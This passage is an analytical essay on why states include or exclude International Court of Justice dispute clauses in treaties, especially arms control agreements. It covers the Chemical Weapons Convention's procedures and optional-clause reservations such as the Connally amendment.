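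These substitutes make it more plausible that an agreement without formal inducements to comply need not be meaningless, as Koremenos (2011) concludes. But they also have weaknesses. Reciprocity favours the party that can rearm faster. Withdrawal is a drastic response to a minor violation, and a state that wants to keep the treaty may tolerate cheating instead. An impartial finding would be most useful when both sides still want the treaty but disagree about whether one of them has broken it.

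### How well the theory stands up

A theory of this kind can easily become a rationalisation. Nobody can directly measure how much reputation a state would lose in court or how many breaches a clause would have prevented, so any treaty can be made to fit by assuming that states included a clause only when its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Guzman admits that the model cannot be used to determine in general whether a larger reputational penalty makes clauses more or less common. It also predicts more clauses in multilateral treaties than in bilateral ones, yet at least 12 of the 20 treaties with clauses in Guzman's own survey were bilateral. Investment treaties explain this result, but the explanation relies on another part of the theory.

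The theories also conflict over security. Arms control gives each side a strong reason to cheat, so Koremenos expects states to want dispute settlement or punishment, and not to comply without it. Guzman expects high stakes to have the opposite effect. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* (2018) describes the same conflict as a dilemma for governments, because fear of cheating favours more legalised agreements while fear of being constrained counts against them. Unless supporters of rational design said in advance which fear would prevail, they could explain a security treaty equally well whether or not it included a court.

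Koremenos's use of separate groups of coders is a safeguard, because those who judged the problem behind an agreement did not code the terms meant to solve it. But negotiators of obscure agreements rarely left a record of their aims, so the coders often had to infer the problem from the agreement's goals and historical background.

Selection bias is harder to correct, because the sample contains only agreements that states concluded, brought into force and registered. It leaves out talks that collapsed because one government insisted on a court and another refused. It also leaves out informal arrangements. States cannot invoke an unregistered agreement before a UN body, including the ICJ, so governments that want to avoid judges have a reason to keep their agreements unregistered, and therefore out of the sample. The sample may therefore overstate how often states provide for settling disputes.

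A country's legal tradition may also matter. The political scientists Emilia Powell and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell found in 2007 that countries with civil law systems, the codified tradition of continental Europe, are more likely to accept the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction than countries with common law or Islamic law systems. Common law countries attach the most reservations to their acceptance. Powell and Mitchell argue that the Court works more like a civil law court, which makes its behaviour easier for civil law countries to predict. Governments may rationally take that predictability into account, but it depends more on the country than on the treaty. Legal tradition also does not explain the great powers' choices well, since France and Russia have civil law systems but no declaration accepting compulsory jurisdiction, while the United Kingdom, a common law country, has one.

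Some findings would count clearly against the theory. If security treaties with similar stakes and parties differed only in whether they had a court clause, and states joined and obeyed both kinds just as readily, the supposed disadvantage of a court would be hard to detect. If drafting records showed that negotiators copied old texts without considering their particular problem, that would suggest they acted out of habit rather than design. And if rulings regularly changed what governments did in matters of war, Guzman would be wrong to assume that a court has little influence when the stakes are high.

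## The argument for accepting the Court's jurisdiction

Some lawyers and governments argue that states should let the Court decide their disputes, including serious ones, and that most of the reasons states give for refusing are excuses. This view goes back to the League of Nations period. Among governments, its main supporters today are small and middle powers.

### Lauterpacht on political disputes

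Hersch Lauterpacht gave the fullest legal defence of this view in his 1933 book *The Function of Law in the International Community*. He examined other lawyers' definitions of a political dispute and concluded that none identified a class of disputes that judges could not decide.

Some writers called a dispute political if no rule of law covered it. Lauterpacht replied that judges in every country meet cases that no legislator foresaw, and decide them by analogy and from general principles. The Permanent Court's Statute required its judges to apply such principles alongside treaties and custom. If no law prohibits what a state has done, the court can still decide the case by rejecting the claim against that state. The International Court of Justice departed from this reasoning most famously in 1996, when it said it could not conclude definitively whether a state could lawfully use nuclear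 weapons if its survival were at stake. But it was giving an advisory opinion, not deciding between two parties.

Other writers relied on the old exception for vital interests. Lauterpacht thought that nearly every serious dispute between states affects such interests to some degree, so a government that decides for itself when the exception applies has promised very little.

Claims to change the law, such as a demand for a neighbour's province, are harder for Lauterpacht's argument to address. He answered that a court can decide such a claim by rejecting it, because the claimant wants new legislation, which national courts do not provide either. He accepted that the world had no proper legislature, so a correct judgment might leave an unjust situation in place. The Court's Statute offers a partial remedy by allowing judges to decide on grounds of fairness instead of law if both states agree,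 but no states have ever used this option.

Lauterpacht concluded that a government that calls a dispute political is describing its own unwillingness to be judged. This is a strong answer to the claim that judges cannot decide such disputes, but it does not show that the government is wrong to be unwilling. Supporters of the Court therefore also need to explain what a state gains by accepting its jurisdiction.

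### What smaller states gain

A small country in a dispute with a large one has few means of pressure outside court. It can seldom threaten sanctions or force, and the larger country can often hold out longer in negotiations. In court, both have the same opportunity to present their arguments. The UN pays the Court's administrative costs, and a trust fund can help states pay for lawyers and experts, as the Swiss FDFA handbook explains.

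Equal procedure does not guarantee impartial judges. Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, cite a statistical study by Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo which found that the Court's judges favour the countries that appoint them and countries that resemble their own in wealth and political system. These leanings may partly cancel out on a bench of fifteen judges from different regions, but they make states less equal before the Court than its supporters suggest.

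A judgment can also help a government give up a claim without appearing to surrender to a rival. The government can tell its public that it is keeping its word by obeying a court, as Libya could when it withdrew from the Aouzou Strip in 1994. Sometimes a pending case is enough to bring about a settlement. In 2008 Ecuador sued Colombia over herbicides that Colombian aircraft sprayed on coca crops near the border. The two governments settled in 2013, before the Court gave judgment, and agreed on a zone in which Colombia would not spray. According to the Swiss FDFA handbook, both acknowledged that an agreement would have been difficult, if not impossible, without the Court's involvement.

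Supporters add that an authoritative ruling can stop a small disagreement from growing into a large one. It can also help states outside the case by clarifying what a rule means, so they can negotiate accordingly. This is plausible for boundaries and fishing zones, where the Court has built up a consistent body of decisions, but it is much harder to show that a judgment prevented a war.

The possibility of a suit may also deter violations. Posner and Yoo, who are sceptical of independent courts, accept that states might settle disputes without going to an effective court because they can predict how it would rule. If so, the number of cases understates the Court's influence. But there would also be no case if a state had never considered the Court at all, so deterrence remains the least proven of these benefits.

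States have used the Court more over time. Vermeer and Akande (2019), in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, count 62 contentious cases between 1946 and 1990 and 88 from 1991 to the start of December 2019, or about three a year in the later period. Ten of the later cases were Yugoslavia's suits over the NATO bombing. Much of the recent growth came from Latin American states suing each other under the Pact of Bogotá. Of the 40 cases that states brought unilaterally on the basis of prior consent from 2000 onwards, 16 invoked a general dispute settlement treaty such as the Pact, compared with 14 of the 71 before 2000.

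### Helfer and Slaughter's reply to Posner and Yoo

The American law professors Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter wrote an article responding to Posner and Yoo's claim that tribunals work better when the disputing states control the judges. They argued that the claim rested on poorly selected evidence, and asked why states would keep creating independent tribunals if these served them so badly.

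| Evidence | Posner and Yoo | Helfer and Slaughter |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunals considered | Eleven systems of adjudication | Fifteen more, of which thirteen are permanent and have compulsory jurisdiction and tenured judges |
| Use | Arbitration grew steadily during the nineteenth century | States arbitrated about 165 disputes from 1900 to 1930, but only about 50 from 1930 to 1990 |
| Compliance with ICJ judgments | 40% under the optional clause, 85.7% under special agreements | Full compliance in nine of fourteen cases since 1987 and partial compliance in five, with no link to special agreements |
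| Compliance in trade disputes | 54% under the older GATT system from 1980 to 1994, not significantly below 73% at the World Trade Organization (WTO) | 42% over the whole life of GATT |
| European courts | They succeed because Europe is a political community | The human rights court then covered 45 states, including Russia, Turkey and Azerbaijan |

The ICJ figures conflict partly because Helfer and Slaughter used a different study, Colter Paulson's review of more recent cases. That review is also small, and researchers can disagree about whether a state has complied, for example when a judgment moves a boundary through uninhabited land. The evidence on arbitration is no firmer. Posner and Yoo report compliance in 206 of the 220 arbitrations for which their source records an outcome, or 94 percent. The source records no outcome for another 247, and if the losing state disobeyed in all of those,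 the rate would be 44 percent.

Helfer and Slaughter also object to treating compliance as the test of success. A treaty that requires states to do only what they already do will produce few disputes, and the losing states will readily comply. If a treaty requires real change, states may obey its tribunal less often, but the tribunal may alter their behaviour more. The objection is a good one and applies equally to the high compliance figures that supporters of the Court cite.

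Helfer and Slaughter argue that an independent tribunal makes a state's promises more credible. If a government can put pressure on the judges, its treaty partners will expect it to escape its obligations when they become inconvenient. Independent judges are more likely to identify and declare a violation, so a state risks more by cheating. Helfer and Slaughter expect this to matter most in treaties with many parties, especially those that require large changes in behaviour, protect something all the parties share, or give rights to private persons.

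If two countries disagree over a migratory fish stock, arbitrators who need to please both may let both catch too much, which harms everyone else who depends on the fish. A similar problem could arise under an arms treaty if two rivals chose a panel that preferred a compromise to a finding of cheating. Helfer and Slaughter concede that such dependent tribunals may work as well as independent ones in disputes between two states that can retaliate against each other.

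Helfer and Slaughter describe judges as having "constrained independence", because governments select them and can rewrite a tribunal's rules, criticise or disobey its rulings, or leave. *Competition and Control* (2008), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, argued that courts need effective controls to clarify the law as their supporters hope, and disputed Helfer's view that the existing controls are sufficient.

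Later events have complicated the argument that states show their preference for independent tribunals by creating them. The WTO's Appellate Body, which had the highest possible independence score on Posner and Yoo's scale, could no longer hear new appeals after December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. Russia stopped being a party to the European human rights convention in 2022, after the Council of Europe expelled it over the invasion of Ukraine. Posner and Yoo had suggested that governments tend to create courts in hopeful moments after great conflicts, and questioned whether such courts could survive ordinary politics.

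The reply is also less useful for security than for other subjects. More than 80 percent of the cases heard by international tribunals up to 2002 came after 1989, but the European courts, where private parties can bring cases, account for much of that growth. Helfer and Slaughter think access for private parties matters at least as much as independence. Only states can bring cases to the ICJ, and Helfer and Slaughter admit that few had accepted its compulsory jurisdiction. They show that a tribunal can be independent and still succeed, but offer little evidence that an independent court would improve an arms treaty.

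### Campaigns for wider acceptance

In 1947, 34 of the 57 UN members, or 60 percent, accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, according to Posner and Yoo. By 2005 the number had risen to 64, but the UN had grown much faster, so the share had fallen to about a third. Several campaigns have tried to reverse this decline.

In 2013, the UN Secretary-General began encouraging states to make declarations under the optional clause and to withdraw reservations that excluded the Court's role in multilateral treaties. The Swiss FDFA handbook followed in July 2014. Switzerland wrote it with the Netherlands, Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Lithuania, Japan and Botswana, and it gives officials model clauses they can copy into a declaration, a treaty or a special agreement.

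Romania started another initiative on 3 November 2021, when it and nine other states launched a declaration encouraging governments to accept the Court's jurisdiction. The Core Group States' *Concept Note* (2021) lists the others as Japan, Liechtenstein, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Poland, Spain and Switzerland. The declaration is a political statement, and endorsing it does not amount to consent to be sued. Governments that endorse it may choose any route to jurisdiction that the Statute allows. In *The rule of law at the national and international levels* (2024), the Permanent Mission of Romania to the United Nations renewed the invitation to all UN members but did not say how many had endorsed the declaration. Romania repeated the call at the General Assembly in 2025.

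The General Assembly has also repeatedly asked states to consider accepting the Court's jurisdiction, most recently in a December 2024 resolution that the *EU Statement* of October 2025 cites. In a 2022 debate recorded by the United Nations, Germany urged other states to make a general declaration, as it had in 2008. Germany's declaration, however, excludes disputes about sending its armed forces abroad.

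These efforts have had modest results. Even with Iceland's declaration, the total has grown by only about five since the handbook appeared. All the governments that wrote the handbook or launched the Romanian initiative had already accepted compulsory jurisdiction, so the campaigns show continued support among states that accept it more than new interest from those that don't.

### The absence of the great powers

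The most serious objection to this argument is that the states that matter most for security mostly do not accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan have declarations in force accepting it, and all three attach reservations on military matters. Acceptance by states such as Iceland and Liechtenstein would not make a war between major powers less likely.

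Supporters can reply that not every dangerous dispute involves a great power. Two middle powers can fight over a border, and a court that helps them avoid fighting is useful even if the United States and China ignore it. Reciprocity also limits the risk middle powers take by accepting the Court's jurisdiction, although a great power could still make a declaration later and sue soon afterwards, unless the other state's reservations prevent this.

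The Court can also hear some cases against the great powers, since many of them have joined treaties with compromissory clauses. Vermeer and Akande count 158 separate claims of jurisdiction based on prior consent, 105 of which relied on a treaty. The United States and Russia have both had to answer treaty-based suits.

Lauterpacht's argument is convincing for smaller states deciding whether to make a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. It is much weaker for an arms agreement that depends on the great powers, because they would have to accept a court's jurisdiction in the agreement itself. The argument gives them no reason to do so if they expect to lose more than they gain.

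### The factual questions that divide the three positions

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much independence a state should give up for the sake of equal treatment. But much of it depends on how the Court and governments behave, and four questions matter most:

- Does the Court stay within the consent that states have given? Governments that distrust judges fear that a limited acceptance will grow into a general one, while supporters expect the Court to respect its limits because it depends on consent for future cases.
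- Do drafted limits hold? If judges enforce reservations and security exceptions as states intended, a government can accept a court for some disputes without exposing its most sensitive decisions.
- Can the Court find facts that a government keeps secret? A tribunal that cannot tell whether a state has cheated adds little to a security treaty, however fair its judges are.
- Do losing states obey, and do they remain under the Court's jurisdiction afterwards? Supporters need obedience to be reasonably common even when the stakes are high. A state that obeys one judgment and then withdraws its consent would give some support to both sides.

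## What arms control treaties say about disputes

No major treaty limiting states' weapons allows one party to take another to the International Court of Justice without the other's consent. The few related treaties that do allow it deal with nuclear theft and terrorism, or with the running of an international agency. The table lists treaties in order, from those with no dispute procedure to those that give the Court the most authority.

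| Treaty | Procedure for disputes | Can one party go to the Court alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol on chemical and biological warfare (1925), Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | None | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | None in the treaty; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and can report violations to the Security Council | No |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties (1972 to 2010) | Private commission of the two governments | No |
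| Seabed Treaty (1971), Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Environmental Modification Convention (1977) | Consultation, then a complaint to the Security Council | No |
| Landmine convention (1997), nuclear prohibition treaty (2017) | Consultation, with help from a meeting of the parties; the Court is not named | No |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Judicial settlement or arbitration by mutual consent; the Court is not named | No |
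| Antarctic Treaty (1959), Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996, not in force), cluster munitions convention (2008) | Consultation, with the Court as one option | Only if the other side agrees |
| Nuclear material convention (1980), nuclear terrorism convention (2005) | Arbitration or the Court at one party's request | Yes, unless either side has opted out |
| IAEA Statute (1956) | The Court, if negotiation fails | Yes |

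Short summaries of arms control treaties can make the Court look more available than it is. Dorn, in *Multilateral Arms Control and Disarmament Treaties*, lists referral to the Court under the Antarctic, chemical weapons and test ban treaties, but all three require both sides to agree. Dorn also places the IAEA Statute's clause beside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although that clause covers only disputes about the Statute, so a state could not use it to bring a claim that a nuclear power had failed to disarm. The treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America, Africa and South-East Asia also allow referral to the Court only if both sides agree.

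Dispute clauses in other fields are often stronger. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang (2018), in *The Dispute Settlement Mechanisms in Major Multilateral Treaties*, examined 236 treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General. Of the 178 with a dispute clause, 140, or 79 percent, let one party refer a dispute to a third party without the other's consent. This is far above Guzman's 20 percent, partly because Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang include conciliation, which is not binding, and referral to a meeting of the treaty's own members. The Court is the main forum in only about a quarter of the 140, and none of those is a disarmament treaty. The sample omits the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention because governments deposited them in Washington, London and Moscow.

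### Commissions and consultations

The United States and the Soviet Union left their disputes to small commissions of their own officials. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. After six years of American complaints, in the commission and in public, Moscow admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

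In a later dispute, the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile with a range forbidden by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the matter, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), a study based partly on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts, concludes that ending a repeatedly violated treaty can be better than letting it become "a monument to what can be ignored". An impartial finding might have helped in 2014, but a court would have needed evidence about the missile that neither government wanted to reveal.

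The Biological Weapons Convention has no article on settling disputes, as Sims (1999) explains in *Article XII*. Article V commits the parties to consult each other about problems, and Article VI allows any of them to complain to the Security Council, which can start an investigation. Cuba obtained the first formal consultative meeting in 1997, after accusing the United States of spraying a crop pest over the island from an aircraft. The chairman reported that the meeting could not reach a definite conclusion because of the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

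Russia used the same article in 2022, a few months after invading Ukraine. It accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories that had received American funding. The two governments replied that the laboratories did public health work. The parties met in Geneva in August and September but could not agree on a conclusion. Russia then made the first complaint under Article VI and proposed that the Security Council set up a commission to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained.

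Both meetings let the accused government answer, but neither produced an authoritative finding. Under a compulsory Court clause, Russia could have sued the United States over the same allegations, which gives Washington a good reason not to want such a clause. But Russia would also have had to prove its case before judges, and a judgment rejecting it would have carried more weight than an American denial.

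### An accusation under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed procedure of these treaties. Suppose Arcadia and Ruritania are both parties, and Arcadia believes Ruritania is making nerve agent at a pesticide factory.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that doubts another's compliance normally begins by asking it for an explanation, which the other state must give within ten days. In October 2021, 45 states used this provision to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia responded with questions of its own.

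If the answer is unsatisfactory, Arcadia can turn to the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention. The Council, made up of 41 elected member states, must forward the request to Ruritania within 24 hours, and Ruritania again has ten days to reply. Arcadia can then ask for further clarification, and the Council can have experts examine the available information. If doubts remain after 60 days, or the matter is urgent, Arcadia may request a special session of the Conference, in which every party has a seat.

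Arcadia can also demand a challenge inspection without completing the earlier steps, and Ruritania has no right to refuse. The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority of all its members, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Ruritania may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors enter, and it has up to 108 hours after they reach the country to let them into the site. These limits give some protection to military and commercial secrets, but the delay also gives a violator time to remove evidence. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

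The inspectors report their findings, and the Council considers whether Ruritania has broken the convention. The Council can ask Ruritania to correct the problem by a deadline. If Ruritania does not, the Conference can suspend some of its rights and, in more serious cases, recommend joint measures such as sanctions. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation, after investigators found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons.

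In the most serious cases, the Conference refers the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Executive Council can do so directly if the case is also urgent. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all UN members, and each of its five permanent members has a veto. Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria over chemical weapons in February 2017.

The International Court of Justice could become involved in three ways. Under Article XIV, Arcadia and Ruritania could agree at any stage to refer their dispute to it. An innocent government that was confident of proving its innocence might agree, but a guilty one would have little reason to. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, argues that the need for mutual consent probably makes the provision redundant. No party had used it by 2019. Dunworth also notes that the convention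 mentions the Court in its general article on disputes but not in Article XII, which deals with violations.

The Conference or the Executive Council could instead ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a legal question, if the UN General Assembly authorised it. This would suit a disagreement about what the convention prohibits better than one about what happened in a factory. But neither body had requested an opinion by 2019, and the parties settled an important legal question themselves in December 2021, when the Conference voted that police use of aerosols that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the convention.

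Finally, Arcadia could sue without Ruritania's new agreement if both had made declarations under the optional clause and no reservation applied. Ruritania might object that Article XIV requires mutual consent, and the Court would have to decide whether that requirement overrides the declarations.

Under Article XIV, a case in The Hague does not affect the rules on clarification and challenge inspection, or the measures against violators, including sanctions. Inspectors could therefore visit the factory while the judges considered the law. This partly addresses the fear that a lawsuit would leave a threatened state waiting for a judgment, although the judges could still be asked to rule on a party's freedom to take its own measures.

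### What negotiators said

Governments left few public explanations for excluding the Court. The 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons had no article on settling disputes, and Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang found nothing in its negotiating records to explain why. Dunworth suggests, as the most likely explanation, that states generally preferred to keep disputes within the treaty's own institutions, but does not attribute this view to the negotiators.

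The best evidence comes from the chemical weapons negotiations. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* (Dorn and Scott, 2000) reports that the United States insisted that the parties should not vote on whether one of them was complying. The final text lets the Conference "review compliance", but the United States maintained that the final decision belonged to each state. The American objection therefore applied to any outside body that might declare a violation, including the International Court of Justice and even bodies in which the United States had a vote.

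Clauses that require both sides to agree before a dispute goes to the Court add nothing to its authority. When negotiators considered such a clause in 1961 for a treaty on diplomatic relations, the Swiss delegate called it "worthless", and the British delegate said it would make the article "quite meaningless". Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang think these clauses are usually compromises that let the Court's supporters keep a mention of it in the text.

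The biological weapons negotiations show how routine this compromise became. From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Its draft article on disputes covered both the protocol and the convention, which would have filled the gap in the original treaty. According to Sims, the article closely followed those in the chemical weapons and test ban treaties and was largely uncontroversial.

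The draft protocol extended the chemical weapons treaty's requirement of mutual consent from referral to the Court to every means of settlement by a third party, which Sims took as a stronger statement of the principle of consent. It also dropped the Executive Council's power to recommend a time limit, which the treaty's negotiators had added after "bitter experience of procrastination" in other disputes. One of the few points still open in 1999 was whether the parties to a dispute "shall" or "may" tell the Council that they had begun consultations.

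The United States rejected the whole draft protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would not do enough to expose violators and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Removing the Court clause would not have saved the protocol, because the main American objection was to what inspectors might see.

### Why the exceptions exist

Governments have accepted stronger dispute clauses in treaties that have little to do with their own weapons. The nuclear material convention applies to material used for peaceful purposes. Its preamble, in the IAEA's text, refers to "the unlawful taking and use of nuclear material", and the treaty obliges states to protect material in international transport and to prosecute or extradite thieves. The nuclear terrorism convention requires similar cooperation against people who use radioactive material to kill or cause damage. Its Article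 4 excludes the activities of armed forces in armed conflict and most of their other official duties, and the convention does not address whether states may lawfully use nuclear weapons. A court applying these treaties could therefore rule that a government should have extradited a suspect, but could not require it to give up a missile.

The clauses also came from a different tradition, that of UN criminal law treaties. Most of the ones Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang studied provide for compulsory arbitration and let states opt out, a pattern that began with a 1973 convention on attacks against diplomats. Under the nuclear terrorism convention, which follows the same pattern, a party must first seek arbitration and can go to the Court if the two sides fail to organise it within six months.

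Even so, several major powers have opted out. The depositary record of the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, dated January 2022, lists about 34 opt-outs still in force, including those of Israel and Pakistan, among more than 160 parties. The Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl lists the parties' declarations to the nuclear terrorism convention under *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism*.

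| State | Nuclear material convention | Nuclear terrorism convention |
|---|---|---|
| China | Opted out | Opted out |
| India | Opted out | Opted out |
| United States | No opt-out from the original convention, but opted out for its 2005 amendment | Opted out |
| France | Rejected the Court but not arbitration | No opt-out |
| Russia | Withdrew the Soviet opt-out in 2007 | No opt-out |
| United Kingdom | No opt-out | No opt-out |

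States seem more likely to be bound by compulsory dispute settlement when it is the default. Only 5 of the 196 parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have opted in to the Court or arbitration. By contrast, 40 of the 178 parties to the UN convention against corruption have opted out of its compulsory clause, leaving more than three quarters bound. Some governments may stay bound because they never considered the question, but others have a firm policy. China has joined 51 treaties with clauses requiring third-party dispute settlement and used almost every opt-out available.

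The IAEA Statute is a stronger exception because it contains no opt-out. Article XVII (reproduced in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1956 Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*) refers unsettled disputes about the Statute to the Court unless the parties agree on another method. The World Health Organization's constitution has a very similar clause. Such clauses mainly serve to settle arguments about an organisation's powers and its members' rights.

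The IAEA can, however, report a state to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards commitments, so in principle Article XVII could reach a serious security dispute. But only states can be parties to cases before the Court, so a state that the Agency's Board had accused could not sue the Agency. It would have to sue another member state, or persuade the Board or the General Conference to seek an advisory opinion. The standard safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty does provide for compulsory arbitration between a state and the Agency, but it excludes the most dangerous disputes, those over a Board finding that the Agency cannot verify that nuclear material has not been diverted to weapons.

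### How the texts bear on the three positions

The pattern fits the sovereignty costs argument best. Russia and the United Kingdom accept compulsory settlement over nuclear material and nuclear terrorism, which would be strange if governments believed that judges could not understand nuclear matters. They accept it where a ruling would affect police, prosecutors or an agency's administration, but not where a ruling could limit their weapons. The American position on chemical weapons also fits, since Washington wanted to judge for itself whether others were complying.

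The texts are weaker evidence that governments designed each treaty carefully, because the biological weapons drafters mostly copied earlier treaties and the nuclear terrorism clause was standard in its field. Timing also matters, because many arms treaties date from a period when governments had largely stopped giving the Court compulsory jurisdiction in new treaties on any subject. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang found only one treaty since 1990 that made the Court the main compulsory forum, a 2008 protocol on electronic documents for road freight. They attribute the decline largely to the *South West Africa* cases. Ethiopia and Liberia had challenged apartheid in what is now Namibia, and in 1966 the Court dismissed their claims without deciding whether South Africa had broken its obligations. Those cases cannot be the whole explanation, because India had already told a conference in 1963 that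 some states doubted the Court's impartiality. Compulsory arbitration remained common in other fields, so the decline of the Court does not explain why arms treaties lack that as well.

Great-power resistance does not fully explain the absence of compulsory clauses either. No nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating the 2017 nuclear prohibition treaty. The negotiators included Austria, Mexico and New Zealand, which all accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction under the optional clause. They could have included a compulsory clause, but the treaty does not mention the Court. Perhaps they wanted to make it easier for nuclear-armed states to join later, or followed the landmine convention. Whatever the reason, the omission weakens the view that smaller states would choose the Court if the great powers did not prevent it.

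None of this shows that leaving the Court out made arms control work better. States have hardly used the clauses that exist, and nobody can compare the Chemical Weapons Convention with an identical treaty that had a compulsory clause. Parties to a treaty that does not mention the Court can still be taken there if their declarations under the optional clause cover the dispute.

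## What states exclude when they accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance

Most states that accept the Court's jurisdiction under the optional clause exclude some disputes. Of the 74 declarations that Penny counted shortly before Iceland made its own, 58 contained at least one substantive reservation. Governments must write down in a reservation what they do not want judges to decide, so these texts are good evidence of what governments fear. The cases that depended on these reservations also help show whether written limits work.

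### The common exclusions

The first four rows of the table use Vermeer and Akande's counts of the reservations in force in November 2019. The last row comes from declarations that governments made between 2017 and 2025. Many declarations belong in several rows.

| Disputes excluded | Typical wording | Declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Those the parties have agreed to settle in another way | "some other method of peaceful settlement" | 44 |
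| Newly filed or single-purpose acceptances (the "anti-ambush" type) | "deposited or ratified less than twelve months prior to the filing" | 25 |
| Domestic matters | "fall exclusively within the domestic jurisdiction" | At least 22, plus 5 that let the state itself decide |
| Armed forces and hostilities | "hostilities, war, armed conflicts" | 16 |
| Claims without prior notice | "at least six months in advance" | 5 |

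Kenya has since withdrawn its declaration, which reduces the number of declarations with military clauses to 15. Canada has added an anti-ambush clause, which raises the number of declarations with such clauses to 26.

The most common reservation excludes disputes on subjects for which states have chosen a specialist tribunal, so that an opponent cannot bring the same dispute to the Court. This does not suggest much fear of judges. The domestic jurisdiction reservation has even less effect in its ordinary form, because it excludes only matters that international law does not regulate, which the Court could not decide anyway.

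Anti-ambush reservations exist because a state can stay outside the optional clause system for decades, safe from suits under it, then deposit a declaration and sue at once. Portugal sued India this way in December 1955, three days after accepting compulsory jurisdiction, and the Court held in 1957 that states with declarations must expect such suits. The usual reservation excludes opponents that accepted jurisdiction only for the dispute in question, which is hard to prove because it depends on their motives. It also excludes any opponent whose acceptance is less than twelve months old, which is easy to check. Spain and the United Kingdom successfully relied on the twelve-month rule in 1999, when Yugoslavia sued them over the NATO bombing three days after depositing its declaration.

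Military reservations vary much more. In the texts the United Nations publishes, Malawi excludes only disputes about "belligerent or military occupation", while Lithuania excludes operations that an alliance it belongs to has approved by consensus or unanimity. Pakistan excludes hostilities and, since 2017, "all matters related to the national security" of the country. Some states have broadened their clauses. In 1994 Greece excluded only defensive military action, but in 2015 it extended the exclusion to military activities and measures that protect its sovereignty, territory or national security. India added national security measures to its clause in 2019.

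Vermeer and Akande suggest several motives. A government may want to keep its freedom to act. It may doubt that the Court would accept its view of the law, for instance on humanitarian intervention or strikes against armed groups in another country. Or it may feel obliged to help an ally with an operation it suspects is unlawful. A government with either of the last two motives has as much reason to fear a correct judgment as a mistaken one.

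About four fifths of the states with declarations have no military clause, although a few of these accept the Court's jurisdiction only for one narrow subject. Many governments are therefore willing to let judges rule on their use of force, but most of the great powers are not among them. Vermeer and Akande observe that the states without any substantive reservations tend to be smaller countries in the Global South. These countries may gain most from compulsory jurisdiction, or they may lack the lawyers to work out which exceptions they need.

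### Reservations that let a state judge for itself

The United States accepted compulsory jurisdiction in 1946, except over domestic matters. Senator Tom Connally persuaded the Senate to add the words "as determined by the United States of America" to that exception. This addition, known as the Connally amendment, let the US government, instead of the Court, decide whether a dispute was domestic. Lawyers call such a reservation self-judging, and several other governments, including France, adopted one.

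A reservation can also work against the state that made it, because reciprocity lets any state it sues invoke the same reservation. This defeated France before the Court in the *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957). Norway and two Norwegian banks had sold bonds to foreign investors, many of them French, before the First World War. France sued under the optional clause, arguing that the borrowers had promised to repay the value in gold.

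The French reservation excluded matters "essentially within the national jurisdiction, as understood by the Government of the French Republic". Norway had no such clause, but it invoked France's by announcing that it understood the dispute to be within its own national jurisdiction. *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* points out that the Court dismissed the case on that ground alone.

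Neither government had questioned whether a self-judging reservation was valid, so the Court did not decide the point. Lauterpacht thought it should have, and he considered the reservation void because the Statute gives the Court the power to settle disputes about its own jurisdiction. In his view, this made France's whole acceptance invalid. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant* also left validity aside, but disagreed with the majority over how to interpret Norway's use of the clause.

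The United States soon faced the same problem in a case about military force. In 1955 Bulgarian fighters shot down an Israeli airliner with Americans on board, and the United States sued Bulgaria in 1957. Bulgaria invoked the Connally amendment, and the United States dropped the case in 1960.

France removed the self-judging words from its declaration in 1959. Only Liberia, Malawi, Mexico, the Philippines and Sudan still have such reservations, and Vermeer and Akande found none in any declaration made after 1972. Governments seem to have concluded that such a reservation hurts them too much when they bring cases themselves. The Court has still not decided whether these reservations are valid.

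### How the Court reads reservations

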